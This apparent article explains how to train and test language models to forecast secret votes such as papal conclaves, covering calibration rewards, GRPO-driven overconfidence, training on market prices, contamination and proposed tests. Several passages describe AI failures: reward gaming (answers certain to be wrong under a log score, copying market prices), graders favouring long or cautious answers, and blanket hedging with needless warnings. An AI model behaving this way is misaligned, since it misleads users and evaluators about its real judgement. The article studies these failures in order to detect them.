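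Many models learn mathematics from a simpler reward, which is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. If Pietro Parolin has a 15% chance of becoming pope and nobody else has more than 2%, naming him earns 0.15 on average and naming anyone else earns at most 0.02. The model therefore earns the most by always naming Parolin, and it earns the same whether it calls him a certainty or a long shot. *Narrow Decision Models* (2026) predicts that this kind of reward will produce overconfident models.

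Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, corrected this by having the model state a confidence c with each answer and subtracting a squared error:

Reward = correct − (c − correct)²

Here "correct" is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. Naming Parolin with 15% confidence now scores 0.02 on average, while naming him with 60% confidence scores -0.18. The model still does best by naming the favourite, but it must also state its confidence honestly. On factual questions, a small model trained this way got 62% right, about the same as with the simple reward (63%). Its expected calibration error, the average gap between stated confidence and actual accuracy, was 0.03, compared with 0.37 under the simple reward.

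The log score would not work in this formula. With natural logarithms, the model would get an average reward of −0.27 for naming Parolin at 15%, but 0 for naming someone who cannot win, at 0%. It would therefore learn to give answers that are certain to be wrong. This problem disappears if the model gives a probability for every candidate instead of picking one.

The log score has an advantage over squared error in training a model to forecast long shots. Giving 0.1% to a cardinal whose real chance is 1% adds less than 0.0001 to the expected squared error, so training on squared error does very little to correct such mistakes. The same error worsens the expected log score by 0.02 bits, which is still small but much easier to learn from.

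Turtel and colleagues trained the same model with five proper scores. The log score gave the lowest calibration error, 0.043, compared with 0.057 for the Brier score and 0.110 before training. The Brier-trained model was very slightly more accurate. The main comparison used one training run per score, so the small differences may be due to chance.

### Learning from questions that have resolved

Reinforcement learning adjusts a model by rewarding some of its own outputs more than others. Turtel, Wilczewski and colleagues (2026), in *Future-as-Label*, applied it to 5,120 questions about news events:

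1. The developers choose a past date and generate a question about something that was settled later.
2. The model reads only articles published by that date. It reasons and gives a probability, four separate times.
3. A second model reads later news and records what happened.
4. Each of the four forecasts receives a log score.
5. The developers subtract the group's average from each score. Training then makes the text behind above-average forecasts more likely and the text behind the others less likely.

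The events have to be more recent than the model's original training data, which could otherwise contain the results. On 293 questions from the forecasting site Metaculus, training improved the model's Brier score from 0.247 to 0.179. A model seven times as large scored 0.211 without this training.

The group comparison has an odd effect when the outcome depends partly on chance. Suppose the real chance of an Italian pope is 30%, and the model's four forecasts are 10%, 20%, 30% and 60%. The table shows how far each forecast's reward is above or below the group's average, using squared error as the penalty.

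| Forecast | If the pope is not Italian | If he is | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | +0.115 | −0.285 | −0.005 |
| 20% | +0.085 | −0.115 | +0.025 |
| 30% | +0.035 | +0.035 | +0.035 |
| 60% | −0.235 | +0.365 | −0.055 |

A correctly unsure forecast never gets the largest reward on a single question. It comes out ahead only on average, so the model has to learn from many similar questions. Even if 100 events each had a 30% chance, the share that happened would typically differ from 30% by 4 or 5 percentage points. There have been only five conclaves since 1978, so a model will have to learn how unsure to be about a conclave mostly from other questions.

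Training on the same conclave repeatedly would make things worse, because the model would memorize the answer "Prevost". *Outcome-based Reinforcement Learning to Predict the Future* (Turtel, Franklin and colleagues, 2025) trained its model on each question only once, in date order, to avoid this.

One event can provide several useful training examples if the evidence changes over time. In *AlphaBet*, Ye, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had a model search for news and forecast the same events on several dates, which turned 1,028 events into 3,965 forecasting tasks. Training on these tasks gave a Brier score of 0.626 (on the scale from 0 to 2, where lower is better), compared with 0.668 when the model trained on one date per event. The improvement was largest for forecasts made more than two weeks before the result, when the evidence was presumably thinnest.

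Ye and colleagues also divide a forecaster's avoidable error into failing to find evidence and failing to report the right probability given what it found. During a conclave there is little evidence to find, so nearly all the avoidable error comes from reporting the wrong probability.

### How a common algorithm teaches overconfidence

Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), a popular training algorithm from DeepSeek, adds a step to this procedure. After subtracting the group's average reward, it divides by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. This is meant to keep updates stable, but it distorts forecasts of chance events.

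In the example, the standard deviation is 0.139 if the pope is not Italian and 0.239 if he is. Dividing by these numbers gives the Italian outcome less weight in training relative to the non-Italian one. The average rewards become +0.22 for the 10% forecast, +0.28 for 20%, +0.22 for 30% and −0.73 for 60%. Training now favours 20%, although the real chance is 30%.

The error then feeds on itself. When the forecasts in a group are close together, dividing by the standard deviation gives training a new target:

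Target odds = real odds × odds the model currently gives

A model that correctly forecasts a 30% chance is pulled towards 16%. Once it reaches 16%, the target falls to about 7%, and then to about 3%. A forecast above 50% rises towards 100% in the same way.

Bereket and Leskovec (2025), in *Uncalibrated Reasoning*, found this pattern in a simulation with 10,000 questions in 20 categories, each with its own hidden chance. With standard GRPO, a very simple model learned to forecast 1% or 99% in every category. When they left out the division, its calibration error fell from 0.239 to 0.002. Accuracy was 75% either way, because forecasts of 99% and 60% both count as predicting yes. The same correction worked when a language model predicted the results of gene experiments.

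Turtel and colleagues found the same effect in a 2025 study of forecasts about real events. With standard GRPO, 39.3% of forecasts were below 10% or above 90%, compared with 7.9% without the division. The model trained without the division sometimes produced gibberish or switched between English and Chinese, so they added penalties for this in later training.

Ye and colleagues showed that the division can make a forecast on a question with many candidates too confident, too flat, or biased towards particular outcomes. In their experiments, it made forecasts too confident and again left accuracy roughly unchanged. Developers who check only how often the model's top-ranked candidate wins could easily miss the problem.

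### Known chances and single outcomes

A model might learn faster if developers could tell it an event's real probability instead of a single outcome. Levy (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Event Forecasting*, tested this with school mathematics problems whose answers were between 25 and 75, treating each answer as a percentage. One version of a small model learned from the answer itself. Another learned from a weighted coin toss that turned the answer into 0 or 100, so an answer of 30 became 100 about 30% of the time. A third was rewarded only for correct formatting.

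The version given the real figures gave the exact answer about 75% of the time. The version given coin tosses did so 65% of the time, slightly worse than the 67.5% for formatting alone. Levy concluded that the noise in single outcomes usually did more harm than good.

That conclusion is probably too pessimistic. Levy used GRPO with the division, and wrote in a note added in October 2026 that this weakens the outcome-based results. The test also counted only exact answers, so moving from 30 to 29 counted the same as moving from 30 to 90. In Bereket and Leskovec's simulation, a model learned the probabilities almost perfectly from single outcomes, but it had about 500 questions for each probability. Levy's model had 512 examples in total, with many different answers. A model can learn well from single outcomes if there are enough similar cases and the algorithm doesn't distort them.

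### What to train towards

Nobody knows the real chances in a conclave, so some developers use market prices as a substitute. Levy trained small models to match the prices of 512 busy Polymarket questions. The models ended up closer to those prices than Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but this shows only that they had become better at imitating the market.

The table shows what a model would learn about Parolin from each target if his real chance was 14% and the odds implied 28%. It assumes unlimited training on similar cases where the odds were wrong by the same amount.

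| Training target | Forecast it would teach | Does it teach imitation? |
|---|---|---|
| Actual outcomes | 14% | Not directly |
| Market prices | 28% | Yes |
| 70% outcome, 30% price | 18% | Partly |
| Outcomes and the spread of human forecasts | Between 14% and 28% | Partly |

Prices have an advantage over outcomes when similar cases are scarce. *Advancing Event Forecasting through Massive Training of Large Language Models* (Lee, Yang and colleagues, 2025) argues that prices are then usually closer to the real chance than outcomes, which are always 0% or 100%. With many similar cases, outcomes become the better guide. For Parolin, the frequency in seven similar conclaves would on average be a better estimate than a price that was 14 points too high, but with only five conclaves, the price would be slightly better.

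Training targets that compromise between the market price and the outcome can still reward a model for copying the price. Lee and colleagues describe earlier work that counted a forecast as correct if it fell between the market price and a value 15 percentage points closer to the outcome. If the price was 60% and the event happened, any forecast from 60% to 75% counted as correct. A model that copied the price would therefore always be counted as correct.

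*Global Merger-Arbitrage Forecasting with Language Models* (2026) blends outcomes with market-implied probabilities, relying more on the market when a takeover has just been announced and uncertainty is high. This makes sense for takeovers, which professional investors study closely. For a conclave, it would teach the model to rely more on the crowd when the crowd is least informed.

*Aligning LLMs with Human Uncertainty* also uses how much people disagree. Its Beta-Bernoulli Calibrator is a small model that reads a question and another model's forecast, then produces a range of plausible probabilities. It learns how wide that range should be from the spread of human forecasts, because outcomes alone can't provide this information. A narrow range centred on 60% and a wide one with the same average imply the same frequency of yes outcomes, so they receive the same score.

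The calibrator improved the Brier score of Claude Sonnet 4's forecasts from 0.146 to 0.128 when it learned from outcomes alone, and to 0.125 when it also learned from people. On Qwen3-32B's forecasts it scored 0.133, slightly better than the 0.137 of the *Future-as-Label* model, which was trained starting from Qwen3-32B. The two methods used different training data, though, and *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* (Xu et al., 2026) calls for a comparison with matched data and computing power.

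The human forecasts behind those results were very accurate, with a Brier score of 0.085. A conclave could mislead the calibrator, because people who read the same newspapers may agree without knowing anything. Polymarket doesn't provide individual forecasts, so the researchers used the spread of its prices over time. If Parolin's price had stayed near 28% for a week, the calibrator would have treated that probability as well established.

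In tests with deliberately damaged human forecasts, random noise and excessive caution did the most harm. The tests didn't include a crowd that overrates famous people.

Training on outcomes can also teach a model to copy the market price if it sees that price while forecasting, because copying usually scores well. Afifi, Kiulian and colleagues (2026), in *Do Your Own Research*, hid market prices during training so that the model had to find its own evidence. When they made prices available in tests, every model they tried moved its forecasts towards the market's, and none reliably beat the market. Hiding prices during training prevents copying, but the model can't learn from that training when to trust a price.

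### Training data that would teach the difference

A model needs examples in which the topic stays the same and the quality of the evidence changes. Trainers can provide these by asking the same question with and without a real leak. One version might contain ordinary coverage of the Peace Prize candidates, and the other would add a document from someone who knew the committee's decision.

Damani and colleagues tried something similar with missing facts. They trained a model on 20,000 questions, removing none, one or both of the two paragraphs needed for each answer. This produced the well-calibrated model described earlier. On other kinds of questions, its calibration error was 0.21, compared with 0.40 before training and 0.46 after training with the simple reward. The improvement partly carried over, but the model was still far from well calibrated on those questions.

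Using leaks about secret votes in this way is only a proposal. If every leak in the training data were true, the model would learn to treat any article that names a winner as reliable. The data should therefore include convincing rumours from people who couldn't know the result. Suppose real leaks name the right winner 90% of the time, rumours do so 20% of the time, and the two are equally common. A model that can't tell them apart does best by forecasting 55% every time, and its average squared error is then 0.12 higher than that of a model that can. Training to reduce this error would therefore strongly favour learning the difference.

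Real examples of sealed deliberations are scarce, and models may have memorized the results of the famous ones. Lee and colleagues propose training on counterfactual events, in which history turns out differently. A developer could write news coverage of an invented conclave that elects someone other than Leo XIV, so that having memorized the real result would not help.

Another proposal is to attach uninformative odds to some questions. Half of the questions might come with real prices from markets where traders had useful evidence, and the other half with odds drawn at random. The text would have to explain why traders could or couldn't know the answer. Without these clues, the model could only learn to give all odds the same partial weight. The clues should also vary, or the model might learn to discount odds whenever the word "conclave" appears, instead of considering what traders could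 know. The nearest published experiment is Afifi and colleagues' comparison of hidden and visible prices, which used only real prices.

Simulated votes could supply the correct probability, which real votes never will. Bereket and Leskovec's categories and Levy's coin tosses already supply it, but neither simulates a vote. The earlier choice between Ana and Ben, with ten articles that all rely on one source, could become a training question whose right answer is exactly 65%.

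In a simulated vote, the developer knows the answer, so training doesn't have to rely on a noisy outcome. *Narrow Decision Models* notes that scoring directly against a known answer reaches the same optimum as reinforcement learning, without the random variation. However, the model may learn patterns that exist only in the simulator. Real cardinals have preferences and talk over dinner, so a model that did well on simulated votes would still need testing on real ones.

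The answer format matters too. Bereket and Leskovec let their model answer only in whole percentages from 1 to 99. An equal chance for each of 133 cardinals is about 0.75%, so a model limited to this format could not give them all the same chance without the total exceeding 100%.

### When the model hedges on everything

Training can also make a model too cautious. Levy tried to train models on the outcomes of real forecasting questions while letting them consult old versions of Wikipedia articles. The models ended up answering 50% to every question, which Levy attributes to noise in the outcomes.

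A model that always hedges can appear successful if the questions are hard enough. Afifi and colleagues' trained model scored 0.254 (lower is better), just ahead of the best of four commercial models at 0.256. Always answering 50% would have scored 0.25, better than all of them. But market prices scored 0.189 on the same questions, so there was useful evidence to find, and a model that always hedged would have missed it.

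The best protection is to mix sealed questions with well-evidenced ones. Suppose half of the training questions have a real chance of 50% and the other half have a real chance of 90%. The average squared errors are:

| Forecasting habit | 50% questions | 90% questions | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always 50% | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Always 70% | 0.29 | 0.13 | 0.21 |
| Always 90% | 0.41 | 0.09 | 0.25 |
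| The real chance each time | 0.25 | 0.09 | 0.17 |

A model that tells the questions apart gains 0.04 over the best single answer. If only 5% of the questions were well evidenced, the gain would fall below 0.01, and a model could do almost as well by hedging on everything. In general the gain is

Gain = x(1 − x)d²

where x is the share of well-evidenced questions and d is the difference between the two chances. It is largest when the two kinds are equally common, which is a reasonable starting point for a training set. Real data would contain many levels of evidence, so the best mix would need some experimenting.

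The sealed questions and the well-evidenced ones also have to overlap in topic. If every sealed question is about a pope and every well-evidenced one is about interest rates, the model can score well by learning to be unsure about popes. It might then hedge on whether a conclave will finish within a week, even though past conclaves help to answer that. The training set should include such questions, along with interest rate decisions that were hard to call and jury trials with strong public evidence.

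Refusals need a score as well. Afifi and colleagues scored each forecast as 1 minus its squared error and each refusal as 0.55. A forecast of 50% always scored 0.75, so a model with no useful evidence did better by expressing its uncertainty that way than by refusing. After training, the share of questions the model answered rose from 79% to nearly 100%.

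## Testing whether a model does this

Public forecasting benchmarks are the obvious first test of whether training has made a model unsure when the evidence is thin. They measure how well models forecast in general, but none of the main ones reports results for sealed deliberations separately.

### What general forecasting tests show

Nel (2025), in *Do Large Language Models Know What They Don't Know?*, built KalshiBench from 300 yes-or-no questions on the Kalshi exchange, all of which closed after 1 October 2025. The five models tested were right 64 to 69% of the time, but their average confidence was 74 to 82%. Calibration error ran from 0.12 for Claude Opus 4.5 to 0.40 for GPT-5.2. Only Opus 4.5 beat a forecast of 40% on every question, 40% being the share that resolved as yes, and it did so narrowly, with a Brier score of 0.227 against 0.240. (Brier scores in this section run from 0 to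 1.)

The larger calibration errors are probably inflated. Models were told to answer yes or no, then give their confidence that the answer was "yes", so a model 90% confident in "no" should have written 10. GPT-5.2 answered "no" 231 times but gave a figure below 50 only once. It seems to have given its confidence in its own answer, so a "no" with 90% confidence was counted as a 90% chance of "yes". On that reading, its confidence averaged 80% and it was right 65% of the time, a gap of 15 points instead of 40.

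Three of the other models seem to have made the same mistake less often. Opus 4.5 answered "no" 191 times and gave 177 figures below 50, so part of its lead may come from reading the instruction correctly. All five models still look overconfident, though Opus 4.5 by only about 5 points.

*Can LLMs Predict the Future?* (Li, Li and Cong, 2026) tested models without search on 3,000 Polymarket questions. On the more recent half, four Claude models scored between 0.183 and 0.192, against about 0.216 for the base rate. Newer versions did no better than older ones. The subject mattered more than the version. Opus 4.6 scored 0.129 on weather and 0.229 on geopolitics, although there were only 34 geopolitics questions. A good average is therefore weak evidence of how well a model forecasts a subject that hardly appears in the test.

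Systems that can search do much better. In July 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters, people with exceptional records in forecasting tournaments. On 11 August a system from the company Cassi AI scored 76.6 on market questions and the superforecasters scored 75.6, according to Dominus. But the human forecasts date from July 2024, and only 57 of the market questions they covered had resolved.

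Metaculus runs a tournament with fresh human forecasts. Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, reports that ten professionals beat a team of the ten best bots by 0.26 points per question, far too little to rule out chance. The professionals had led by 20 points in the second quarter of 2025. Alexander (2026), in *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, concludes that AI now equals or beats top humans on traditional forecasting questions, and that researchers need to learn how this success declines on less traditional ones.

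Unlike most benchmark questions, a conclave has many possible outcomes. KalshiBench and the Polymarket test contain only yes-or-no questions. Metaculus reports that in its spring 2026 tournament, the bots trailed the professionals by 5.0 points on multiple-choice questions and led by 3.5 on numerical ones. Only nine questions were multiple-choice, so this is weak evidence at most. The tournament's categories include law and elections, but not secret votes.

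Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* describes what seems to be the closest thing to a test on a closed committee, a *Financial Times* comparison of an AI system, the market and superforecasters on Federal Reserve decisions since November 2024. Good Judgment sells superforecasts, so it has an interest in the result. The AI did as well as the market, but its written reasoning for one meeting described heavy reliance on market-based trackers, which would be a problem when forecasting a conclave. The test also covers only about a dozen decisions, because the Fed holds eight meetings a year.

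In *Wisdom of LLM Crowds*, Douven (2026) dropped questions that depended on inside information a language model could not reach. This rule makes sense for comparing models on what they can work out, but applied strictly, it would exclude every question about a conclave's result.

### Too few conclaves

Suppose a model gives conclave favourites a 30% chance and they really win 15% of the time. To show this, a tester needs enough events that a correct model would rarely fail the test and an overconfident one usually would. The usual standards are a 5% chance of wrongly failing a correct model and an 80% chance of catching the error. If p₀ is the stated chance and p₁ the real one, the number of events needed is about

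n = [(1.645 × √(p₀(1 − p₀)) + 0.842 × √(p₁(1 − p₁))) / (p₀ − p₁)]²

With 0.30 and 0.15 this gives 49.4, or about 50 events. The tester would conclude that the model overrates favourites if nine or fewer of the 50 won. That would happen 4% of the time if the model was right and 79% of the time if the real chance was 15%.

There have been 11 conclaves since 1900, so the evidence would reach the 5% significance level only if the favourite lost every time. Even if the favourite's real chance of winning was 15%, that would happen just 17% of the time. Turning each conclave into 133 yes-or-no questions doesn't help, because one outcome settles all of them.

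Gross overconfidence is easier to detect. If a model gives favourites a 60% chance when they really win 15% of the time, six events are nearly enough. The tester would fail the model if at most one of the six favourites won. That would happen 4% of the time if the 60% forecasts were right, and 78% of the time if the true rate were 15%. The six Nobel Prizes could provide that many events in a single year.

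Pooling conclaves with prizes, committee votes and other secret decisions would produce 50 events in a few years, but it assumes that the model makes much the same mistake on all of them. Suppose the model gives a 30% chance to each of 25 prize favourites and each of 25 options before various committees. If 15% of the favourites win and 45% of the committee options are chosen, the overall rate is 30%. The model then looks perfectly calibrated, even though its forecasts were too high for the favourites and too low for the committee options.

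Something similar happens with human forecasts. EconoTimes' *Study Finds Collective Forecasts Tracked Outcomes Across 12 Domains* (2026) describes an analysis of about one million questions and contracts in which crowd forecasts generally matched what happened but were systematically biased in some highly consequential areas.

A better pool would group events by what outsiders can know instead of by institution. It would put the Peace Prize with the conclave, and a well-signalled rate decision with votes by other bodies whose members speak in public. The tester should still publish each institution's results separately, even when an institution has only three or four.

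The pooled events also need to be fairly independent. Suppose 50 jury trials come from five cities, ten from each, and a model's errors within a city have a correlation of 0.1. By the formula used earlier for overlapping news reports, the 50 trials provide about as much evidence as 26 independent ones.

Comparing two models takes fewer events than checking whether either is calibrated. Murphy found that differences in question difficulty accounted for 62% of the variation in scores. If both models answer the same questions, most of that variation cancels out, so roughly 38 shared questions give as precise a comparison as 100 separate questions for each model. But the better model may still be badly overconfident.

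### When the model already knows the result

Testing models on past conclaves would avoid the wait, but the results may be in their training data. This problem, called contamination, can make a poor forecaster look good. Suppose a tester thinks there is a 50% chance that a model has seen the 2025 result. Suppose also that the model would name Robert Prevost 95% of the time if it had seen the result and 2% of the time if it hadn't. If the model names Prevost, the chance that it has seen the result rises to 98%.

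Telling the model to ignore what happened later doesn't work reliably. Li and colleagues cite research in which instructions to forget did not reproduce real ignorance. A model that has learned the result may also give Prevost 6% instead of 95%, which would look like modest insight.

Douven measured the effect on 15 models and 254 questions from Manifold, a prediction market that uses play money. Every model with enough older questions to compare was 5 to 26 percentage points more accurate on questions that had resolved before its training ended than on later ones. On the original 208 questions, the average forecast of a group of small models had a Brier score 36% higher (worse) than that of a group of large commercial models. On 94 questions that resolved after every model's training had ended, the gap was 9%. Claude Opus 4.6 fell from second place to ninth, and the small LLaMA 3.1 8B rose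 from fourteenth to sixth. The exact ranks are noisy with so few questions, but the results show that a leaderboard that mixes old and new questions can be misleading.

A model may have seen the result even if its probabilities are moderate. Two Gemini models gave more extreme probabilities on questions whose answers they could have seen. The Claude models were also more accurate on such questions, but their probabilities weren't noticeably more extreme.

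Even the date when a model's training ended can be hard to establish. For GPT-5.2, Nel lists October 2025 and Douven lists September 2024. The model could be tested on the May 2025 conclave only if Douven's date is right. Li and colleagues began their recent set on 30 June 2025 but list a January 2026 cutoff for Claude Sonnet 4.6, so that model may have seen some of the answers. Before using a past conclave, a tester should turn off search and ask the model several times, in different words, who the pope is. If the model mentions Leo XIV even once, the tester should rule it out.

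The comparison with betting odds needs matching dates too. The training data of a model whose training ended in March 2025 doesn't include Pope Francis's death, so without search the model can't fairly be compared with odds from May. Douven therefore compared each model with the Manifold price on the day its training ended. The models' Brier scores were still 1.6 to 2.6 times as high as the market's. Claude Sonnet 4.6, the best of them, scored 0.273 against the market's 0.132. For markets with no bets by the relevant date, Douven used the opening price. Leaving those markets out changed the range only slightly, to 1.4–2.7.

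Search can also reveal the result. Murphy's system filtered searches by date, used a second model to remove pages that revealed later events, cut off data at the forecast date and blocked sites that would reveal the answer. An audit still found later information in about 1.5% of the remaining search results. If a forecaster read 40 results per question and the leaks were spread at random, about 45% of questions would have at least one leak. Leaks probably cluster on fewer questions, but for a conclave, one sidebar mentioning "Pope Leo XIV" is enough to reveal the result. *AI forecasting in 2026* argues that claims that AI matches superforecasters have not yet been tested rigorously enough to rule out leakage or noise.

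The cleanest way to use real outcomes is to collect forecasts before the announcement and store them with a date. A developer could start now with every major prize and committee vote. A useful record for conclaves will take years to build, so the developer also needs tests that don't depend on outcomes. The four tests below are proposals, and nobody seems to have published results from using them on sealed votes.

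### The same question with different false odds

The tester asks the same question in many separate conversations, changing only the betting odds in the prompt. Some conversations show the favourite at 20%, some at 60% and some show no odds at all. The tester rescales the other candidates so that the odds still add up to 100%. The pull of the odds is then

Slope = (log odds of answer 2 − log odds of answer 1) / (log odds shown 2 − log odds shown 1)

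A slope of 0 means the model's answers don't change with the odds it is shown, and a slope of 1 means the log odds of its answers change by as much as the log odds shown. Suppose a model answers 18% when shown 20% and 50% when shown 60%. In log odds, its answers rise from −1.52 to 0 while the odds shown rise from −1.39 to 0.41, so the slope is 1.52/1.79, or about 0.85.

Those answers also exactly fit the averaging rule for discounting odds, with a weight of 0.8 on the odds and 10% as the model's own estimate. A weight of 0.8 is too high for a conclave, where even 0.5 is fairly generous.

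A tester has to work out what slope to expect, because the slope isn't the same as the weight. The table shows the expected slope for a model that estimates 15% before it sees any odds.

| Where the prompt says the odds come from | Weight they deserve | Answer when shown 20% | Answer when shown 60% | Slope |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A random number generator | 0 | 15% | 15% | 0 |
| Bettors on a conclave, discounted heavily | 0.3 | 16.5% | 28.5% | 0.39 |
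| Bettors on a conclave, discounted by half | 0.5 | 17.5% | 37.5% | 0.58 |
| Professional traders on a rate decision | 0.9 | 19.5% | 55.5% | 0.91 |

A good model would have a slope near zero for the random numbers, roughly 0.4 to 0.6 for the conclave, and close to 0.9 for the rate decision. The differences matter more than the exact values because they show whether the model accounts for what the people who set the odds could know.

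A model that ignores every number in its prompt would do very well on the conclave but fail on the rate decision, so the test needs both. A model could also resist the false odds because it remembers the real ones. If it has read that Polymarket had Pietro Parolin at 28%, it may reject 60% from memory rather than by judgement. Testers can avoid this by inventing a committee, and by switching off search so that the model can't look up the real odds.

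This test needs few answers per question. If repeated answers have a standard deviation of 0.3 in log odds, 20 answers at each of the two levels will usually measure the slope to within about 0.1. The tester should repeat the test on several questions, though, because 40 answers to one question don't show how the model behaves on others.

### Adding and removing a leak

A model that discounts odds and gossip should still respond to real evidence. The tester can check this by writing a file of ordinary coverage about an invented prize, then adding one document at a time. Suppose the model initially gives a candidate named Okafor a 3% chance of winning.

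| Added document | Reasonable forecast for Okafor |
|---|---|
| A columnist with no link to the committee predicts that she will win | 3 to 4% |
| An anonymous post says that "insiders know" she has won | Perhaps 5% |
| The committee's website briefly shows a press release announcing her win, the night before the ceremony | About 90% |
| The same press release, but from a week before the committee's final vote | Well above 3%, and well below 90% |

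The estimate rises only to 90% because committees sometimes prepare announcements for several finalists. Going from 3% to 90% means treating the document as about 290 times as likely to appear if Okafor has won as if Okafor has lost, while going from 3% to 4% means treating the column as only 1.3 times as likely. A tester can compare these ratios across models that start from different estimates.

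Next, in the same conversation, the tester says that the leaked press release was a forgery and links to proof. The forecast should return to about 3%. If it stays at 20%, the model is still giving weight to evidence that it has accepted as false.

The main danger is that the model may raise its forecast when it sees words such as "leaked" and "confidential", regardless of who wrote them. The tester should therefore include dramatic documents from people who couldn't know the result and dull ones from people who could, such as an invoice for engraving Okafor's name on the medal. In the missing-information study described earlier, a forecaster accepted most of the false articles it saw, so a large rise after a genuine leak proves little until the tester has also shown the same model convincing fakes.

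### An invented body with invented candidates

A tester can rule out memorised results by inventing a council of 40 members, giving it rules and 12 candidates, writing some news coverage, and simulating the vote 10,000 times. Each candidate's share of the wins is then the right forecast, to within a fraction of a percentage point. According to Alexander, researchers at the Forecasting Research Institute do something similar with *Freeciv*, a clone of the strategy game *Civilization*, because they can replay a game many times and see the whole range of outcomes.

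The simulation should reflect the uncertainty of someone who has read only the coverage, so each run should draw new values for everything the coverage doesn't reveal, including who supports whom. If the tester instead decides once that 25 members support one candidate and then runs the vote 10,000 times, that candidate may win nearly every time, but a forecaster who can't see those preferences has no reason to expect it.

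Suppose the strongest candidate wins 14% of the simulations and the other 11 win about 7.8% each. The extra penalty for a forecast is the sum of its squared distances from these figures. The extra penalty is 0.0035 for an equal split and 0.105, or 30 times as large, for a forecast of 45% for the strongest candidate and 5% for each of the others. A tester can therefore get a clear answer from one question, where real results would require several elections.

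The tester can then add 20 accurate profiles of one candidate's childhood and career, none of which would be more likely to appear if that person had won. The forecast should barely change. If it climbs from 14% to 30%, the model is wrongly treating the amount of coverage as evidence.

A model may also do well because it gives equal chances to any list of unfamiliar names. To catch this, the tester should give some of the invented councils useful public evidence, such as 18 members who have announced how they will vote and have always kept their word. A model that recognises the case as fiction may expect the underdog to win or favour the person described first, so the tester should shuffle the order and write the coverage as plainly as possible.

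The answer key is only as accurate as the simulator, so the tester should use several voting models. If the favourite's chance is 10% in one, 14% in another and 19% in a third, a forecast of 45% is too high under all of them.

### Changing the candidates' names

A famous name can raise a forecast by itself. To measure this, the tester gives the model a file on the candidates, asks for a forecast, and repeats the question with the names changed. If the model gives a man with Parolin's career a 22% chance under Parolin's name and a 14% chance under an invented one, the name added 8 percentage points.

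Some of those 8 points may be justified, because the model might know something relevant about Parolin that the file leaves out. A stricter version of the test uses two invented candidates. The file makes one of them famous through a long list of headlines that contain no news about votes, and the test then swaps their names. The swap changes only which candidate has the headlines, so the forecasts should follow the candidates' support among the members.

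Changing names also helps check for contamination. If a model gives Prevost 40% under his own name and 2% under another, its training data probably included the result. But a model can still identify him from his birth in Chicago and his work in Peru. The tester should change the biography as well, keeping only the features that might matter to voters, such as his age and the kind of office he holds.

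A model that gives every candidate an 8% chance will pass the renaming test, so equal forecasts under both names are a good result only if the model also responds to relevant facts. To check this, the tester should change a fact that ought to matter, such as by moving ten declared supporters from one candidate to another, and see whether the first candidate's chance falls and the second's rises.

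### Grading the wording

The tester has to grade complete answers as well as numbers. This guide gives one point for each check that applies.

| What to check | Earns the point | Doesn't |
|---|---|---|
| The favourite's chance | "About 15%" | "The leading contender" |
| Whether the words fit the number | "Probably won't win", at 15% | "Likely to win", at 15% |
| Everyone else | Says how much probability is left for people it hasn't named | Lists five names as if nobody else could win |
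| The reason for doubt | "The bettors can't see the votes" | "Anything can happen" |
| Betting odds | Gives the source, the time and what the bettors could know | "Markets suggest" |
| A supposed leak | Explains how the source could know | "The winner has reportedly leaked" |

The earlier sample answer that called Parolin "the front-runner" because of his diplomatic experience would score zero out of four, since it mentions neither odds nor a leak. The longer answer that gave him a 15% chance would score five out of five. Graders should adjust the guide for special requests, such as when a user wants just one name for an office sweepstake.

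Graders shouldn't know who won. Otherwise they may mark down a careful answer because it gave the winner only a 2% chance, or reward a lucky guess. Two people should independently grade the same sample of answers, and if they often disagree, the grading guide needs clearer examples.

A second language model can grade thousands of answers, but it may give higher grades to answers that are long or sound cautious. To check for this, the tester can change only the favourite's chance in a good answer, from 15% to 60%, leaving "probably won't win" in place, and the grade should fall. Adding three paragraphs about Parolin's career to the original answer should not raise its grade.

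The most direct check is to have people read the answer and write down what chance of winning they think it gives the favourite. If the model's estimate was 15% and the typical reader writes 40%, the wording has failed, even if the answer earned every point.

### Catching a model that always hedges

A model that gives every favourite a 15% chance and adds a polite warning would do quite well on many of these tests. Neither false odds nor names would change its forecasts, and its forecasts for an invented council might be close to correct. It would fail when the press release appeared on the committee's website, because its forecast would stay at 15%.

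The tester should build questions in pairs that differ only in the strength of the evidence, and report the difference between the two forecasts. If the evidence supports giving a favourite a 15% chance in one version and a 90% chance in the other, a good model's forecasts will differ by about 75 points. A model that always hedges will give nearly the same forecast for both. Reporting only the average error across both versions could hide this hedging.

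Ordinary questions with real outcomes help here because there are plenty of them. For a set of forecasts grouped by their stated probability, the Brier score splits into three parts, a method that Li and colleagues also use:

Brier score = calibration penalty − resolution + uncertainty

Resolution measures how far the outcome rates in the groups differ from the overall rate. In the invented set of 400 trials described at the start, uncertainty is 0.16 and neither forecaster has a calibration penalty. The forecaster who gave an 80% chance of conviction every time has a resolution of zero, while the one who studied the evidence has a resolution of 0.0675.

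Detecting excessive caution also takes far fewer real events than detecting that a model gives a favourite 30% when the real chance is 15%. Suppose a model gives 60% to rate decisions that officials have signalled clearly, and the real chance is 95%. If at least nine out of ten decisions go as signalled, the tester can conclude that the model is too cautious. Nine or more would go as signalled 5% of the time if the real chance was 60%, and 91% of the time if it was 95%. The Federal Reserve makes ten rate decisions in about 15 months.

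Models sometimes hedge on questions that don't ask for a forecast. A user who asks how many votes a candidate needed in the 2025 conclave should get "89", with no remark about how unpredictable conclaves are. The tester can include a few such questions and count the unnecessary warnings.
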